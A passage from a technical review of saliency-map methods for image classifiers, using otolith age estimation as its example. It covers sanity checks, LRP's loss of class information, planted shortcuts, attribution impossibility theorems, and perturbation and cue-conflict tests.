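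Higher overlap does not necessarily mean a better explanation. Qiu multiplied a classifier's heatmap by a map from a second network trained without diagnoses. At the usual threshold, the share of boxes with an IoU of at least 0.1 rose from 53% to 64%. But the combined map agreed less well with the changes in the classifier's output when Qiu covered parts of the image. Choosing the heatmap method with the highest overlap can therefore favour a map that locates the lesion better but explains the prediction less well.

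### Finding rare shortcuts across a dataset

An average overlap score can hide a shortcut that affects only a few images. If 40 of 2,000 otolith photographs contain a paper label, and the label holds 60% of the relevance in each, its average share across all the photographs is only 1.2%.

Hinns and Martens (2025), in *Aggregating Local Saliency Maps for Semi-Global Explainable Image Classification*, address this with segment attribution tables. Software divides each image into named segments, such as eyes, background and watermark. For each segment k, the table records the size of its mean relevance, this time including negative scores:

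aₖ = |Σ Rᵢ over segment k / number of pixels in segment k|

The table also ranks the segments within each image, so images with different overall levels of relevance are easier to compare. SpRAy could split a watermark that appears in four corners into four clusters, but a segment attribution table has a single row for it.

There are two ways to pool the tables. Relative pooling averages a segment's relevance only over the images that contain it, while absolute pooling averages over all images and counts the relevance as zero where the segment is absent. Suppose the label has a mean relevance of 0.02 in the 40 photographs that contain it, and the nucleus has 0.005 in all 2,000. Relative pooling keeps these values and ranks the label first. Absolute pooling reduces the label to 0.0004 and ranks the nucleus first. Relative pooling is therefore better for finding rare shortcuts, as long as the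 table also shows how many images contained each segment.

Hinns and Martens tested the tables by adding watermarks to random corners of zebra photographs. They trained networks to tell zebras from horses, varying the share of zebra training photographs with a watermark. They then made LRP heatmaps for a test set in which every zebra photograph had a watermark. The watermark stood out in the tables once about 15% of the zebra training photographs had it. Accuracy stayed fairly stable until the share passed 25%. At the highest shares, the network relied completely on the watermark and classified every zebra without one as a horse.

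The shortcut was therefore visible in the tables before it was visible in the accuracy. However, the watermark was rare only in the training photographs, so the test does not show how well the tables work when few of the pooled images contain the shortcut. A biologist with an existing archive would face that situation.

In a second test, they used photographs of six activities, each usually shown in one setting, such as climbing on rock walls. They compared a network trained on these photographs with one trained on more varied settings. For the three activities they show, the second network assigned more relevance to the person and generally less to settings such as rock and water. But the person was the top segment in only one of the six tables, so even the second network depended heavily on the background.

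For otoliths, the segments could include the nucleus, the inner zones, the crowded outer zones, the fingers, the background and any visible part of the other otolith. Relevance on the light and dark bands would need to be measured separately. If it were +0.3 on the light band and −0.3 on an equally wide dark band, the mean for the whole zone would be zero, even if the network relied on the contrast between them.

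The method also depends on a person or software naming the right segments. If the software merges a label with the background, the label has no row of its own. A weak lamp has no row either, because it darkens every segment at once.

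## When does a heatmap misrepresent what the model relies on?

The overlap between a heatmap and an expert mask is informative about the model only if the heatmap reflects what the model computes. Some widely used methods produce much the same map whatever the network has learned. Others produce maps that depend on what the network has learned, but either cannot show a cue that has no fixed location or give scores that don't measure whether the model relies on the features experts use.

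### Heatmaps of networks with random weights

*Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) proposed a test called parameter randomisation. A network stores what it has learned in its weights, so replacing them with random numbers destroys its ability to classify images. If the heatmap stays the same after this change, it was not explaining anything the network had learned. The researchers randomised the weights in steps, from the output layer down to the first layer, and compared each new heatmap with the original.

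Their largest network was Inception v3, the design that Moen and colleagues trained on otoliths. Randomising more of its layers changed the plain gradient and Grad-CAM maps but hardly changed the guided backpropagation maps.

With integrated gradients and gradient × input, the maps for a photograph of a bird still showed the bird's shape after the researchers had randomised several blocks of layers. But the signs of the scores no longer matched, so the rank correlation between the original and new signed scores fell to about zero almost immediately. *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) also reports this drop for integrated gradients after randomising only the last layer.

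The bird remains visible because both methods multiply a gradient by the pixel's value, so the photograph shows through even when the gradient is random. An otolith on a black background would be an extreme case. With a black baseline, every background pixel has zero relevance, so the otolith's silhouette appears on the map whatever the weights are.

Adebayo and colleagues also trained networks on images with shuffled labels. These networks reached more than 95% accuracy on the training images by memorising them, but could only guess on new ones. The gradient and Grad-CAM maps again changed substantially. Guided backpropagation still gave positive relevance to most of a handwritten digit, so a person could easily mistake its map for a sensible explanation.

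A researcher could do the same with otoliths by shuffling the read ages among the fish and training a network to memorise them. If that network's heatmaps also highlighted the nucleus and the outer edge, the same pattern in heatmaps from the network trained on the unshuffled ages would not be evidence that it had learned how those structures change with age.

Adebayo and colleagues also use a network with one 3 × 3 filter, a ReLU and a final sum to explain why untrained filters respond to edges. The gradient at a pixel depends only on which of the nine neurons covering that pixel are active. In an evenly lit area, the nine are usually all active or all inactive, so the gradient is constant. Across an edge, only some are active, so the gradient changes. Even a random filter can therefore trace the outline and bands of an otolith.

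The clear contours in the guided backpropagation maps by Martinsen and colleagues are poor evidence that their network measured the outline, because a network with random later layers might have given similar contours.

### How the positive-only LRP rule loses information

Guided backpropagation is one of many methods that modify the ordinary backward calculation. Sixt, Granz and Landgraf (2019) examined eight of these methods in *When Explanations Lie* and found that all except DeepLIFT, which compares an image with a reference image, produced heatmaps that depended little on the network's later layers. They also found a bug in the earlier study's code that had kept guided backpropagation maps unchanged when the early layers were random. The maps do respond to early layers, but changing the last layer has almost no effect on them.

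One of the eight methods was LRP, including the positive-only rule (α = 1, β = 0) that Ordoñez and colleagues used for halibut. At each layer, this rule multiplies the relevance by a matrix of non-negative fractions, which specify how much each neuron passes to each of its inputs. The whole calculation is a product of such matrices:

R = Z₁⁺ Z₂⁺ … Zₙ⁺ r

Here r is the relevance at the output, which starts entirely on the class to explain, and Zₗ⁺ is the matrix for layer l.

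Suppose every layer has two neurons, and each neuron passes 60% of its relevance to the neuron directly below and 40% to the other. If all the relevance starts on the left output, the split is 0.6 to 0.4 after one layer, 0.52 to 0.48 after two, and about 0.5002 to 0.4998 after five. Starting on the right output gives the same numbers in reverse, so after five layers the maps for the two outputs are almost identical.

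Sixt and colleagues prove that, under fairly mild conditions, a long product of non-negative matrices approaches a matrix of rank 1, which maps every vector to a multiple of the same fixed vector. The choice of output then affects only the map's overall strength, and this difference disappears when software scales each map to its own maximum.

Negative contributions can prevent this. If each neuron in the example passed 1.5 times its relevance to the neuron directly below and −0.5 times to the other one, the total relevance would stay the same, but the difference between the two maps would double at every layer. Sixt and colleagues found that the common setting of α = 2 and β = 1 still lost most of the information. Much larger values kept more of it, but the large positive and negative scores made the maps noisy.

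They tested this on 200 photographs with VGG-16, a 16-layer convolutional network, and other network designs. For each photograph, they compared the map for the correct class with the map for a random class, using the structural similarity index (SSIM), which is 1 for identical images. SSIM was very close to 1 for the affected methods and between 0.4 and 0.8 for the others. In a photograph of a cat and a dog, the positive-only LRP maps for "Persian cat" and "King Charles spaniel" were nearly indistinguishable.

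The loss can occur even in a small network. When Sixt and colleagues started with random relevance at the output of a six-layer network, two different starting points produced maps with a median cosine similarity above 0.999999, where 1 means identical patterns. Occlusion, Grad-CAM, SmoothGrad and integrated gradients do not have this particular problem.

Sixt and colleagues suggest that few people noticed because most standard test photographs contain only one kind of object. In those photographs, a map for the wrong class highlights the same object as a map for the right one, so it looks reasonable.

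### What this means for the halibut heatmaps

Ordoñez and colleagues used the positive-only rule on VGG-19, which is VGG-16 with three more convolutional layers. If they applied the rule in every layer, the heatmaps for age 13 and age 3 in the same fish would probably have looked almost the same. The maps could show which parts of the otolith strongly activated the early filters, but not which parts led the network to predict age 13.

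This makes it more likely that the average maps and clusters differed between age groups only because otoliths look different as they grow. The later layers, which turn visual features into an age estimate, may not have influenced those differences. Some of the unexpected relevance at the rear edge of older otoliths could also be a response to a sharp contour rather than to evidence of age.

Ordoñez and colleagues may have used a different rule in the final, fully connected layers, as many LRP studies do. Sixt and colleagues tested this kind of combination of rules on VGG-16. Changing the later layers changed the maps, but mostly in how strongly each broad area stood out. The fine pattern within each area stayed the same. If the halibut maps were made this way, they could contain some information about how much the network relied on the nucleus compared with the edge, but little about which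 details it used within either region.

The problem does not affect the results from networks trained on silhouettes or size-standardised otoliths, because those results do not depend on heatmaps. A simple check would be to compute heatmaps for several ages from the same otolith. If the maps for 3, 13 and 23 were nearly identical, differences between the average maps could not show how the network distinguishes those ages.

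Class-insensitive maps are less of a problem for tasks where the image contains little conflicting evidence. Sixt and colleagues give the example of Alzheimer's disease, where the whole brain is affected and small local features can be enough for a diagnosis. Age classes are harder to separate, since an otolith contains evidence compatible with several neighbouring ages.

### The dispute over randomisation tests

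In *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022) objected to using the randomisation test to rank heatmap methods. Several of them had helped to create LRP. They found that guided backpropagation and several versions of LRP did badly on randomisation tests but were better than the gradient, gradient × input and integrated gradients at finding the regions that affected the network's output. Blurring the regions with the highest relevance in their heatmaps lowered the output more.

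One reason for the disagreement is that the randomisation test rewards noise. When two maps A and B have similar average scores, their SSIM depends mainly on this factor:

(2σ_AB + C) / (σ_A² + σ_B² + C)

Here σ_AB is the covariance of the two maps within a small patch, σ_A² and σ_B² are their variances, and C is a small constant. If the maps are unrelated noise, their covariance is about zero, and so is the similarity. A method that ignored the network and produced random dots would therefore get an almost perfect score. Gradients in deep networks resemble noise, which may partly explain why they score well.

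Binder and colleagues also argue that randomising the later layers leaves much of the network unchanged. If the early layers do not respond to a uniform background, changing the later layers cannot make that background relevant. Many modern networks also have skip connections, which carry a layer's input past that layer unchanged. When the researchers randomised one layer of ResNet-34, which has these connections, the scores for the 1,000 classes stayed strongly correlated with the original scores, so a faithful heatmap should also have stayed similar.

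Strong activity in early layers also tends to remain influential in later ones. Suppose one group of neurons is ten times as active as another group of the same size, and the next layer's weights are random. According to their theorem, when the strong group's total contribution is positive, the weak group's is larger only about 3% of the time. A bright, high-contrast otolith edge could therefore remain prominent in the heatmap after the model's weights are randomised, even if the heatmap method works correctly.

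These are good reasons not to rank methods by how much their maps change. But the criticism of the positive-only LRP rule still holds, because Sixt and colleagues also compared maps for two classes in the same trained network, without randomising anything, and VGG-16 has no skip connections. The blurring results are compatible with theirs, because in a photograph with only one object, a map can mark the object correctly, and so pass a blurring test, without showing why the network chose one class over another.

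Binder and colleagues accept that a heatmap should change when a network's behaviour changes. They recommend randomising the network's weights only as a yes-or-no test of whether they affect the heatmap at all. A failure needs an explanation, but a heatmap can pass and still be wrong.

Other researchers have found that the result depends on the task. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) describes tests on images with several objects, only one of which determines the label. Both guided backpropagation and the plain gradient highlighted the right object, and their maps differed visibly from those of a random network. A method has less chance to show such a difference when each photograph contains a single object, as otolith photographs do. A biologist could therefore place two otoliths in each image and train the network to age only the left one. A useful method should then highlight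 the left otolith, although that result would not show which part of it the network used.

Researchers have also changed the heatmap methods. *A Simple Saliency Method That Passes the Sanity Checks* (2019) uses the gradients of all the outputs, instead of just one, to make the classes compete for each pixel. With this change, LRP and gradient × input pass the checks. But Sixt and colleagues found that a related approach, subtracting the map for the other classes, did not fix LRP's underlying loss of information.

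Researchers still disagree about what these maps mean. *Unifying Perplexing Behaviors in Modified BP Attributions through Alignment Perspective* (2025) proposes that modified backpropagation methods recover the input information a network uses, instead of scoring how much each input matters. If so, a clear nucleus on such a map could mean that the network used information from the nucleus, but the map would not show how many years that information added to the prediction.

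If a model's heatmaps change when its weights are randomised, this shows only that the maps depend on the weights. Some researchers still conclude more than this. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) reports that the maps of a new vision transformer changed greatly after randomisation, and concludes that the highlighted regions are what the model sees.

### Shortcuts that researchers planted

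Researchers who plant a shortcut in the training images know which cue the network uses, unlike those in the halibut study. In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) used three tasks: estimating bone age from hand X-rays, grading arthritis from knee X-rays, and recognising dog breeds. They added a hospital tag, a pattern of vertical stripes or a blurred background to the training images of one class. In one version of the bone-age task, every X-ray of a child before puberty had the tag "MGH".

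They then checked that the network had learned the shortcut by adding it to images the network had assigned to other classes. They counted a network as relying on the shortcut if more than 85% of these images switched to the class with the shortcut, and as normal if fewer than 10% switched for every class and every planted cue.

The four heatmap methods were the plain gradient, SmoothGrad, integrated gradients and guided backpropagation. The researchers calculated each map's structural similarity (SSIM) to an ideal map that highlighted only the tag. The figures below compare networks that relied on the tag with normal networks shown the same tagged images.

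| Method | Bone age: relied / ignored | Knee: relied / ignored | Dogs: relied / ignored |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | 0.65 / 0.56 | 0.51 / 0.42 | 0.71 / 0.76 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.66 / 0.53 | 0.49 / 0.48 | 0.76 / 0.73 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.67 / 0.46 | 0.47 / 0.41 | 0.79 / 0.77 |
| Guided backpropagation | 0.81 / 0.61 | 0.76 / 0.63 | 0.88 / 0.81 |

The first number in each pair shows that the methods could highlight a tag that the network used. The second measures how closely the map resembled the ideal tag map when the network did not use the tag. On dog photographs, the plain gradient map resembled the ideal tag map slightly more when the network ignored the tag than when it used it. Someone who saw only the map for the network that ignored the tag could easily have concluded, wrongly, that the network was using the tag as a shortcut.

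Some of this similarity may come from empty areas, since SSIM treats two blank patches as identical. This makes the absolute values hard to interpret, but the small differences within most pairs are still a warning. A hot spot on a paper label in an otolith photograph does not prove that the network relies on the label, because many methods highlight its sharp edges anyway.

Adebayo and colleagues then tested ordinary images without the tag, which may be all a biologist has if the shortcut is unknown. On the bone-age task, guided backpropagation gave very similar maps for normal networks and networks that relied on the tag, with a structural similarity (SSIM) of 0.75. The other three methods gave less similar maps, with SSIMs of 0.35 to 0.39. But a user with one network has no normal network to compare it with, and two normal networks can also give different maps.

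*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) compares explanations from networks with and without a shortcut, and argues that some explanation methods may detect unknown shortcuts. This comparison can show that the maps contain information about the shortcut, but a biologist still has to recognise the shortcut in a single network's maps.

The blurred background was harder to detect than the tag or stripes, even when the researchers knew about it, and none of the heatmap methods reliably showed that a network relied on the blur. This matters for otoliths because focus, compression and resizing can differ between laboratories without leaving an obvious mark in the image.

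In the same study, 200 people rated whether they would recommend a dog-breed network for use, from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). About half had trained a machine-learning model before. For a network with a shortcut, the median rating was 4 without an explanation and 3 with SmoothGrad maps. It stayed at 3 even when the researchers had told people about possible shortcuts. The maps seem to have made people more cautious, but not enough to reject the network.

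Only one group clearly rejected it, with a median of 2. That group knew about the possible shortcuts and used TCAV, which measures how strongly a concept chosen by the user affects an output. Because the user has to suspect a concept before testing it, TCAV would not help a biologist who had never thought that the network might use the tag.

A heatmap can be hard to interpret even when it reveals a shortcut. Birchfield (2026) shows why with a small experiment in *Introduction to Computer Vision*, lecture notes written largely by an AI model. Birchfield trained one network to tell cats from cars in tiny colour photographs, with 300 training images per class, and a second on the same photographs with a white square of 5 × 5 pixels added to the top left corner of every car image.

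The second network was 98% accurate on test images with the marker and 63% accurate without it, so it depended on the marker. The normal network's accuracy barely changed, at 83.5% and 86.5%. Birchfield then measured how often the peak of a heatmap fell inside the square where the marker belonged.

| Network and test images | Plain gradient | Grad-CAM |
|---|---|---|
| Normal network, marker present | 0% | 0% |
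| Shortcut network, marker present | 96% | 100% |
| Shortcut network, no marker | 56% | 92% |

The book counts the 92% in Grad-CAM's favour, because the map exposed the shortcut even in images without the marker. This is reasonable if the network treats the marker's absence from the corner as evidence for "cat". But the peak could also come from how this network's filters respond near a corner, whatever the corner contains, and the percentages do not distinguish between these explanations.

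Either way, the map highlights an ordinary patch of background. Birchfield knew what to look for, but a biologist who saw a highlighted corner in an otolith photograph would not know whether the network was relying on the absence of a label, the background or the edge of the image. The experiment used one simple task and a marker that never moved, so the percentages are weak evidence of how often Grad-CAM would reveal a less obvious shortcut.

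### Cues that have no location

A heatmap divides a prediction among pixels, but some cues, such as otolith size, are properties of many pixels together. A network can measure size in several ways that give different heatmaps.

If an otolith appears as a white silhouette of 1,000 pixels on a black background, a network that counts each white pixel as 0.01 years will predict an age of 10 years. With a black baseline, integrated gradients gives each white pixel a relevance of 0.01, so the map highlights the whole otolith evenly. A second network that measures the distance between the top and bottom edges could give a map with two bright strips. If a third network compares the nucleus with the outline, the nucleus may stand out too. All three networks judge age by size, but a reader could conclude from the maps that the first uses the otolith's interior, the second its edge and the third its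 nucleus.

A heatmap can be even more misleading when the network relies on overall brightness. Suppose a network estimates age only from the average brightness of the photograph. Its gradient is then the same at every pixel, so an integrated gradients map with a black baseline reproduces the photograph, including the light and dark bands of the annual zones. A biologist could conclude that the network relies on the zones, although shuffling the pixels would not change its prediction.

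The gradient does contain information about small changes in size, but a normal heatmap does not show it. If s is the factor by which the otolith grows, the chain rule gives

df/ds = Σᵢ (∂f/∂xᵢ)(∂xᵢ/∂s)

The second factor is the change in pixel i as the otolith grows. On a dark background, growth mainly brightens pixels along the outline. Suppose growth brightens 100 of these pixels by one unit each, and the gradient at each is +0.02 years per unit. The predicted age then rises by about 2 years.

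Now suppose the gradient is +0.02 at the 50 pixels along the upper edge and −0.02 at the 50 along the lower edge. The contributions cancel, so growth doesn't change the predicted age. But moving the otolith upward brightens the upper pixels and darkens the lower ones, which raises the predicted age. A map of absolute gradients looks the same for both networks, even though the first responds to the otolith's size and the second to its position under the camera.

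Blur and sharpness are also relationships between pixels, since they depend on how quickly brightness changes from one pixel to the next. In the experiments by Adebayo and colleagues, only the background was blurred, so a map could at least have highlighted the blurred area. When a lens or a resizing program softens the whole photograph, a map has no particular area to highlight.

Even a heatmap that divided the prediction perfectly among the pixels could fit several explanations of what the model relies on. To tell them apart, a researcher has to test the property itself, for example by changing the otolith's size while keeping its other features the same.

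### What the impossibility theorem rules out

In *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) proved a more general limit for methods that satisfy completeness and linearity. Completeness means that the scores add up to the difference between the model's prediction for the input and its prediction for the baseline. Linearity means that if a model adds separate functions of each feature, each feature's score depends only on its own function. Integrated gradients and Shapley values have both properties, which many people see as a reason to trust them.

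The theorem also assumes that the feature can vary around its present value and that the baseline includes values outside the range the user is asking about. The family of possible models must also be rich enough to combine any behaviour near the image with straight-line behaviour elsewhere. Ordinary ReLU networks of reasonable size meet this condition.

Suppose a model predicts age from otolith height alone. It predicts 10 years for an otolith 8 mm high and 6 years for the baseline, which is 4 mm high. Completeness then requires height to have a relevance of 4 years, however the prediction changes between 4 mm and 8 mm.

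| Model | Predictions between 4 and 8 mm | Relevance of height | Effect of a slightly larger otolith |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Rise steadily from 6 to 10 years | 4 | Age rises |
| B | Rise to 12 years at 7 mm, then fall to 10 | 4 | Age falls |
| C | Rise to 10 years at 6 mm, then stay level | 4 | No change |
| D | Start at 10 years, dip, then match A near 8 mm | 0 | Age rises |

Models A, B and C have the same score but respond differently to a small change in size. Model D behaves exactly like A near 8 mm, but its score is zero because its prediction for the baseline is also 10 years. A positive score therefore does not mean that a larger otolith would raise the predicted age, and size can still affect the prediction when the score is zero.

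Bilodeau and colleagues express the general result in terms of a test. Suppose a user looks at a feature's score and decides whether the model is sensitive to that feature. Sensitivity is the probability of correctly detecting a sensitive model, and specificity is the probability of correctly clearing an insensitive one, each measured on the model for which the test does worst. The theorem states that

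specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity

Tossing a coin gives 0.5 for both, which already reaches this limit. No way of interpreting the scores can guarantee a better result.

The guarantee has to hold for every model in the family, including strange ones that training might never produce, so the theorem does not show that integrated gradients fails on a particular otolith network. To see what happens in practice, Bilodeau and colleagues trained ten networks on each of three standard image collections. On 20 test images, they asked whether changing a single pixel by up to 10% of its range would affect the output, and whether raising or lowering the pixel would increase the output.

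On images, all the methods tested did little better than guessing, including the plain gradient, SmoothGrad and LIME, which the theorem does not cover. On tabular data with a few features, these simpler methods were sometimes much better than integrated gradients and Shapley values. The image test was demanding because it used single pixels, which usually have very little effect, while a biologist normally asks about a nucleus or an edge with hundreds of pixels. The theorem extends to groups of features, but these experiments do not show how often the methods would fail on whole structures.

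They also did not test LRP or Grad-CAM. Grad-CAM's scores do not add up to the prediction, so the theorem does not apply to it. LRP conserves relevance, but its total usually does not equal a difference from a baseline prediction, so the theorem does not automatically apply to it. This does not make either method reliable, but a case against them needs other evidence, such as the loss of information that Sixt and colleagues found.

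Despite the theorem, the common methods recover the effect of each feature exactly when the model is linear. For any model, the plain gradient correctly gives the effect of a sufficiently small change to the input. For larger changes, a researcher can measure the effect by running the model repeatedly on altered inputs.

Bilodeau and colleagues calculate how many runs this takes. If the output can change no faster than a known rate L, a test with n random changes within a range δ can detect an effect of at least ε with probability

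1 − (1 − 2ε/(Lδ))ⁿ

The test never gives a false positive in the paper's setting, because a model that does not respond to the feature gives the same output every time. If 2ε/(Lδ) is 0.1, 22 runs are enough for a 90% chance of detecting a response. The number of runs needed grows exponentially with the number of features that change independently, and the paper's example with ten pixels needs about 20,000. Otolith size is much easier to test than a group of separate pixels, because a researcher can vary it with a single number.

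Work from 2026 has not removed these limits. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) traces many failures to choices that papers do not report, such as the baseline, the backward rule or how images are altered. It recommends reporting these choices before interpreting a map. If an otolith study reports using integrated gradients but omits the baseline, readers cannot tell which difference in predicted age the map explains.

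*The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) addresses a different problem, which arises when features are strongly correlated. Suppose two networks predict age equally well, but one depends more on otolith size and the other more on the relative size of the nucleus. A single ranking that puts either feature first is wrong for one of the networks. Giving each network its own ranking is faithful but not stable, because the ranking changes between networks, and calling the features equal leaves the ranking incomplete. The paper gives a computer-checked proof that no ranking can be faithful, stable and complete at once when such networks exist.

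A heatmap can still be right about one particular network despite this result. But a biologist should not assume that it also describes the next network trained on the same fish, because the main proxy cues for age in otoliths are strongly correlated.

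## Which experiments can test what a heatmap suggests?

A hot spot on the outer edge of an otolith suggests that the network relies on the edge. If it does, changing the edge should change the predicted age. A researcher can test this by altering that part of the image and running the same network again. But almost any alteration changes the output a little, so the test also needs a comparison.

### Removing regions in order of relevance

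*Evaluating the visualization of what a Deep Neural Network has learned* (Samek, Binder and colleagues, 2015) introduced a standard procedure, the region perturbation curve. A program ranks the regions of an image by their relevance in the heatmap. Starting with the most relevant, it replaces them one at a time with random pixel values and records the network's score after each replacement. The researchers replaced 100 squares of 9 × 9 pixels, or 15.7% of each image. If the heatmap is faithful, the score should fall quickly.

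The area over the perturbation curve (AOPC) summarises the fall:

AOPC = (1/(L + 1)) Σₖ [f(x₀) − f(xₖ)], for k = 0 to L

Here x₀ is the original image, xₖ is the image after k replacements, and L is the number of steps. The researcher averages the result over all images. Suppose a network predicts 15 years for an otolith, then 13, 12 and 11 as the researcher replaces the three regions that the heatmap ranks as most relevant, one after another. The differences are 0, 2, 3 and 4, so the AOPC is 2.25 years. If replacing regions in random order gives 14.5, 14 and 14, the AOPC is only about 0.6 years, so the regions ranked highest affect the prediction more than regions chosen at random.

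Samek and colleagues also used random order as their baseline. They tested three heatmap methods on 5,040 images from each of three collections, and the LRP maps did best. On one collection, plain gradient maps did worse than random order.

When a network predicts age as a number, the measure needs to use the absolute change in predicted age. Removing a region can make some fish look older to the network and others younger, and these signed changes would cancel in an average over many fish.

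### Masking one structure

A perturbation curve tests how well a heatmap ranks regions, but a biologist usually wants to know about a particular structure. If masking the nucleus changes the predicted age by an average of 3 years, and masking an equally large patch elsewhere in the otolith changes it by 2.5 years, there is little evidence that the model relies on the nucleus in particular.

The control patch should also have the same shape, because a difference in shape alone could change the result. Song, Cha and Seo (2023), in *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain*, removed 30% of each photograph in a bird species dataset and trained new networks on what was left. The networks were 73% accurate when the missing pixels were scattered at random, but 44% accurate when they formed one rectangle. An existing network might instead react more strongly to scattered pixels, because they add many small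 edges.

Annual zones are especially hard to match with a control region. Shifting the mask by half a zone works for overlap scores but not for masking, because covering the light bands destroys the count just as covering the dark ones does. Comparing blurs in two directions might be a better control. Blurring from the nucleus towards the edge merges the bands, while blurring along the bands leaves them countable. The researcher could adjust the two blurs until they change the pixel values by the same average amount. A network that counts zones should react much more to the blur that merges the bands.

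Erasing zones one at a time would be an even more specific test. The predicted age should fall by about one year for each zone erased. If it changes by five years after the first erasure, the network is probably reacting to the editing.

When pixels are removed from an image, a network's accuracy can fall far more because the image is unfamiliar than because information is lost. In *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018) replaced a random 90% of the pixels in ImageNet photographs with the average colour. The accuracy of a network trained on normal photographs fell from about 77% to 0.5%. New networks trained on the altered photographs reached 64%, so the remaining pixels still contained most of the information needed.

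### An example from the human eye

*LensAge index as a deep learning-based biological age* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2023) used masking to examine a network that estimates a person's age from photographs of the eye's lens. The network's average error was 4.82 years per person for photographs taken with a narrow beam of light. The Grad-CAM heatmaps highlighted the lens. The researchers masked the lens's cortex (outer layer), nucleus (core) and capsule (surrounding membrane) in turn to see whether particular parts mattered.

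They then compared the errors for different types of cataract, which cloud different parts of the lens.

| Masked structure | Cataract type with larger errors | Adjusted odds ratio (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Cortex | Cortical | 1.23 (1.16–1.31) |
| Nucleus | Nuclear | 1.24 (1.16–1.33) |
| Capsule | Subcapsular | 1.12 (1.02–1.22) |

An odds ratio above 1 means that larger errors were associated with the matching type of cataract. For example, when the cortex was masked, errors were larger in eyes with a cloudy cortex than in eyes with other cataracts. Every eye in that comparison had the same structure masked, so the unfamiliar look of the mask cannot easily explain the difference.

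The odds ratios do not measure how many years masking added to the error or which structure the network relied on most. The methods describe no control mask of equal size. The analysis used predictions for the masked images, so part of the association could have existed before masking if the network was already less accurate for one type of cataract. Comparing each eye's error before and after masking would remove this problem.

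The same approach could work for otoliths. A researcher could mask the fingers in otolith images from fish of the same age and check whether the predicted age changes more for otoliths with long fingers than for those with short ones.

### Retraining after removal

Hooker and colleagues proposed ROAR ("remove and retrain") to deal with the problem that removing pixels creates images unfamiliar to the network. The researcher makes heatmaps for all training and test images, replaces the pixels rated most relevant in each image with the average colour, and trains new networks from scratch on the altered images. If the heatmaps marked the informative pixels, the new networks should be much less accurate than networks trained after random removal. On three large photograph collections, plain gradients, guided backpropagation and integrated gradients did no better than random removal. Two methods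 that combine many noisy gradient maps did much better.

A test on artificial data shows why the researchers retrained the model. Only 4 of the 16 features were informative, and they removed the features in the worst possible order, starting with the uninformative ones. Without retraining, accuracy fell quickly, as if the ranking were good. With retraining, accuracy stayed level until 75% of the features had been removed and only the informative ones remained.

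Unlike masking, ROAR tests whether a new network can still predict the answer from what remains, as the silhouette experiment did for halibut. Hooker and colleagues acknowledge that this new network is not the one that produced the heatmaps, but they argue that if accuracy falls, the removed pixels were very likely informative to the original network too. If accuracy does not fall, the pixels may have been useless, or other pixels may have contained the same information, as is likely with otoliths.

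Removing pixels can also leave behind information that a network can use. If a heatmap highlights the whole outline of an otolith, ROAR replaces the outline with a grey ring of the same size, and a new network could estimate age from the ring.

Song and colleagues found another weakness in ROAR by smoothing heatmaps with a simple filter. The filter had no access to the network or the photographs, so it could not have added information about the network. Smoothing still improved the ROAR result in 76 of 81 comparisons, apparently because it made the removed areas more compact. A smooth Grad-CAM map could therefore score better on ROAR than a detailed map of annual zones, even if the detailed map were more faithful.

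### Putting two cues in conflict

A cue-conflict test uses images in which two cues, such as shape and texture, point to different answers. Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018) developed it in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture* because networks did badly on silhouettes and line drawings, and the researchers could not tell whether the cause was the missing texture or the unfamiliar style. They used software to give objects the texture of something else, such as elephant skin on a cat. Among answers that matched either cue, people chose the shape 95.9% of the time and ResNet-50 chose it 22.1% of the time. A ResNet-50 trained on photographs with randomly replaced textures chose the shape 81% of the time, so the test can detect differences that come from training.

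The two cues were not equally strong, though, because the software put the texture in the background as well as on the object. *Signal Strength and Noise Drive Feature Preference in CNN Image Classifiers* (2022) reports that when researchers made the background white and then gradually restored its texture, the network's preference for texture rose in proportion.

Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, also object that a network may follow the more conspicuous cue when two cues conflict without depending on it in ordinary images, so they weakened one cue at a time. ResNet-50 kept 80% of its original accuracy when they smoothed away texture, but only 28% when they cut the image into a 6 × 6 grid and shuffled the pieces, which destroys local shapes. People kept 98% and 76% of their accuracy in the same two tests.

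No filter removes one cue and leaves the others untouched. Burgert and colleagues found that ordinary (Gaussian) blurring removed more texture than an edge-preserving filter, but also damaged shape more. Shuffling pieces of an image adds artificial edges between them. In an otolith image, ordinary blurring would soften the outline and the fingers along with the zones.

### A cue-conflict test for otoliths

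No published otolith study seems to have run the following test, so it is a proposal. It needs no artificial images, because fish that grow at different rates already put size and zone count in conflict. The researcher selects fish that the network did not see in training, with otoliths of equal size but different numbers of zones, and others with equal numbers of zones but different sizes. The next step is to fit

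predicted age = b₀ + b₁ × zones + b₂ × size

b₁ is the change in predicted age for one more zone at the same size, and b₂ is the change for one more millimetre at the same zone count. The table shows three otoliths and three imaginary networks. The second network calculates age as twice the height in millimetres, minus 5, and the third averages the predictions of the first two.

| Otolith | Counts zones | Uses size | Uses both |
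|---|---|---|---|
| 8 zones, 8 mm high | 8 years | 11 years | 9.5 years |
| 14 zones, 8 mm high | 14 years | 11 years | 12.5 years |
| 8 zones, 10 mm high | 8 years | 15 years | 11.5 years |
| **b₁ and b₂** | 1 and 0 | 0 and 2 | 0.5 and 1 |

If b₁ is near 1 and b₂ is near 0, the predictions follow the number of zones regardless of the otolith's size. If b₁ is near 0 and b₂ is clearly positive, they follow size. The coefficients can also take intermediate values, which is an advantage over a test that only identifies which of two cues has more influence.

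It matters which fish the researcher selects, because larger fish normally have more zones. If the correlation between size and number of zones in the sample is 0.9, the standard error of b₁ is about 2.3 times as large as it would be if they were uncorrelated. At a correlation of 0.5, it is only 1.15 times as large. The researcher could reduce the correlation by choosing similar numbers of fish with few and many zones within each narrow range of sizes.

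Errors in the zone counts can make a network that counts perfectly appear to use size. Let V be the variance of the true zone count among otoliths of the same size, and E the variance of the reader's random errors. For such a network, the expected value of b₁ is

V/(V + E)

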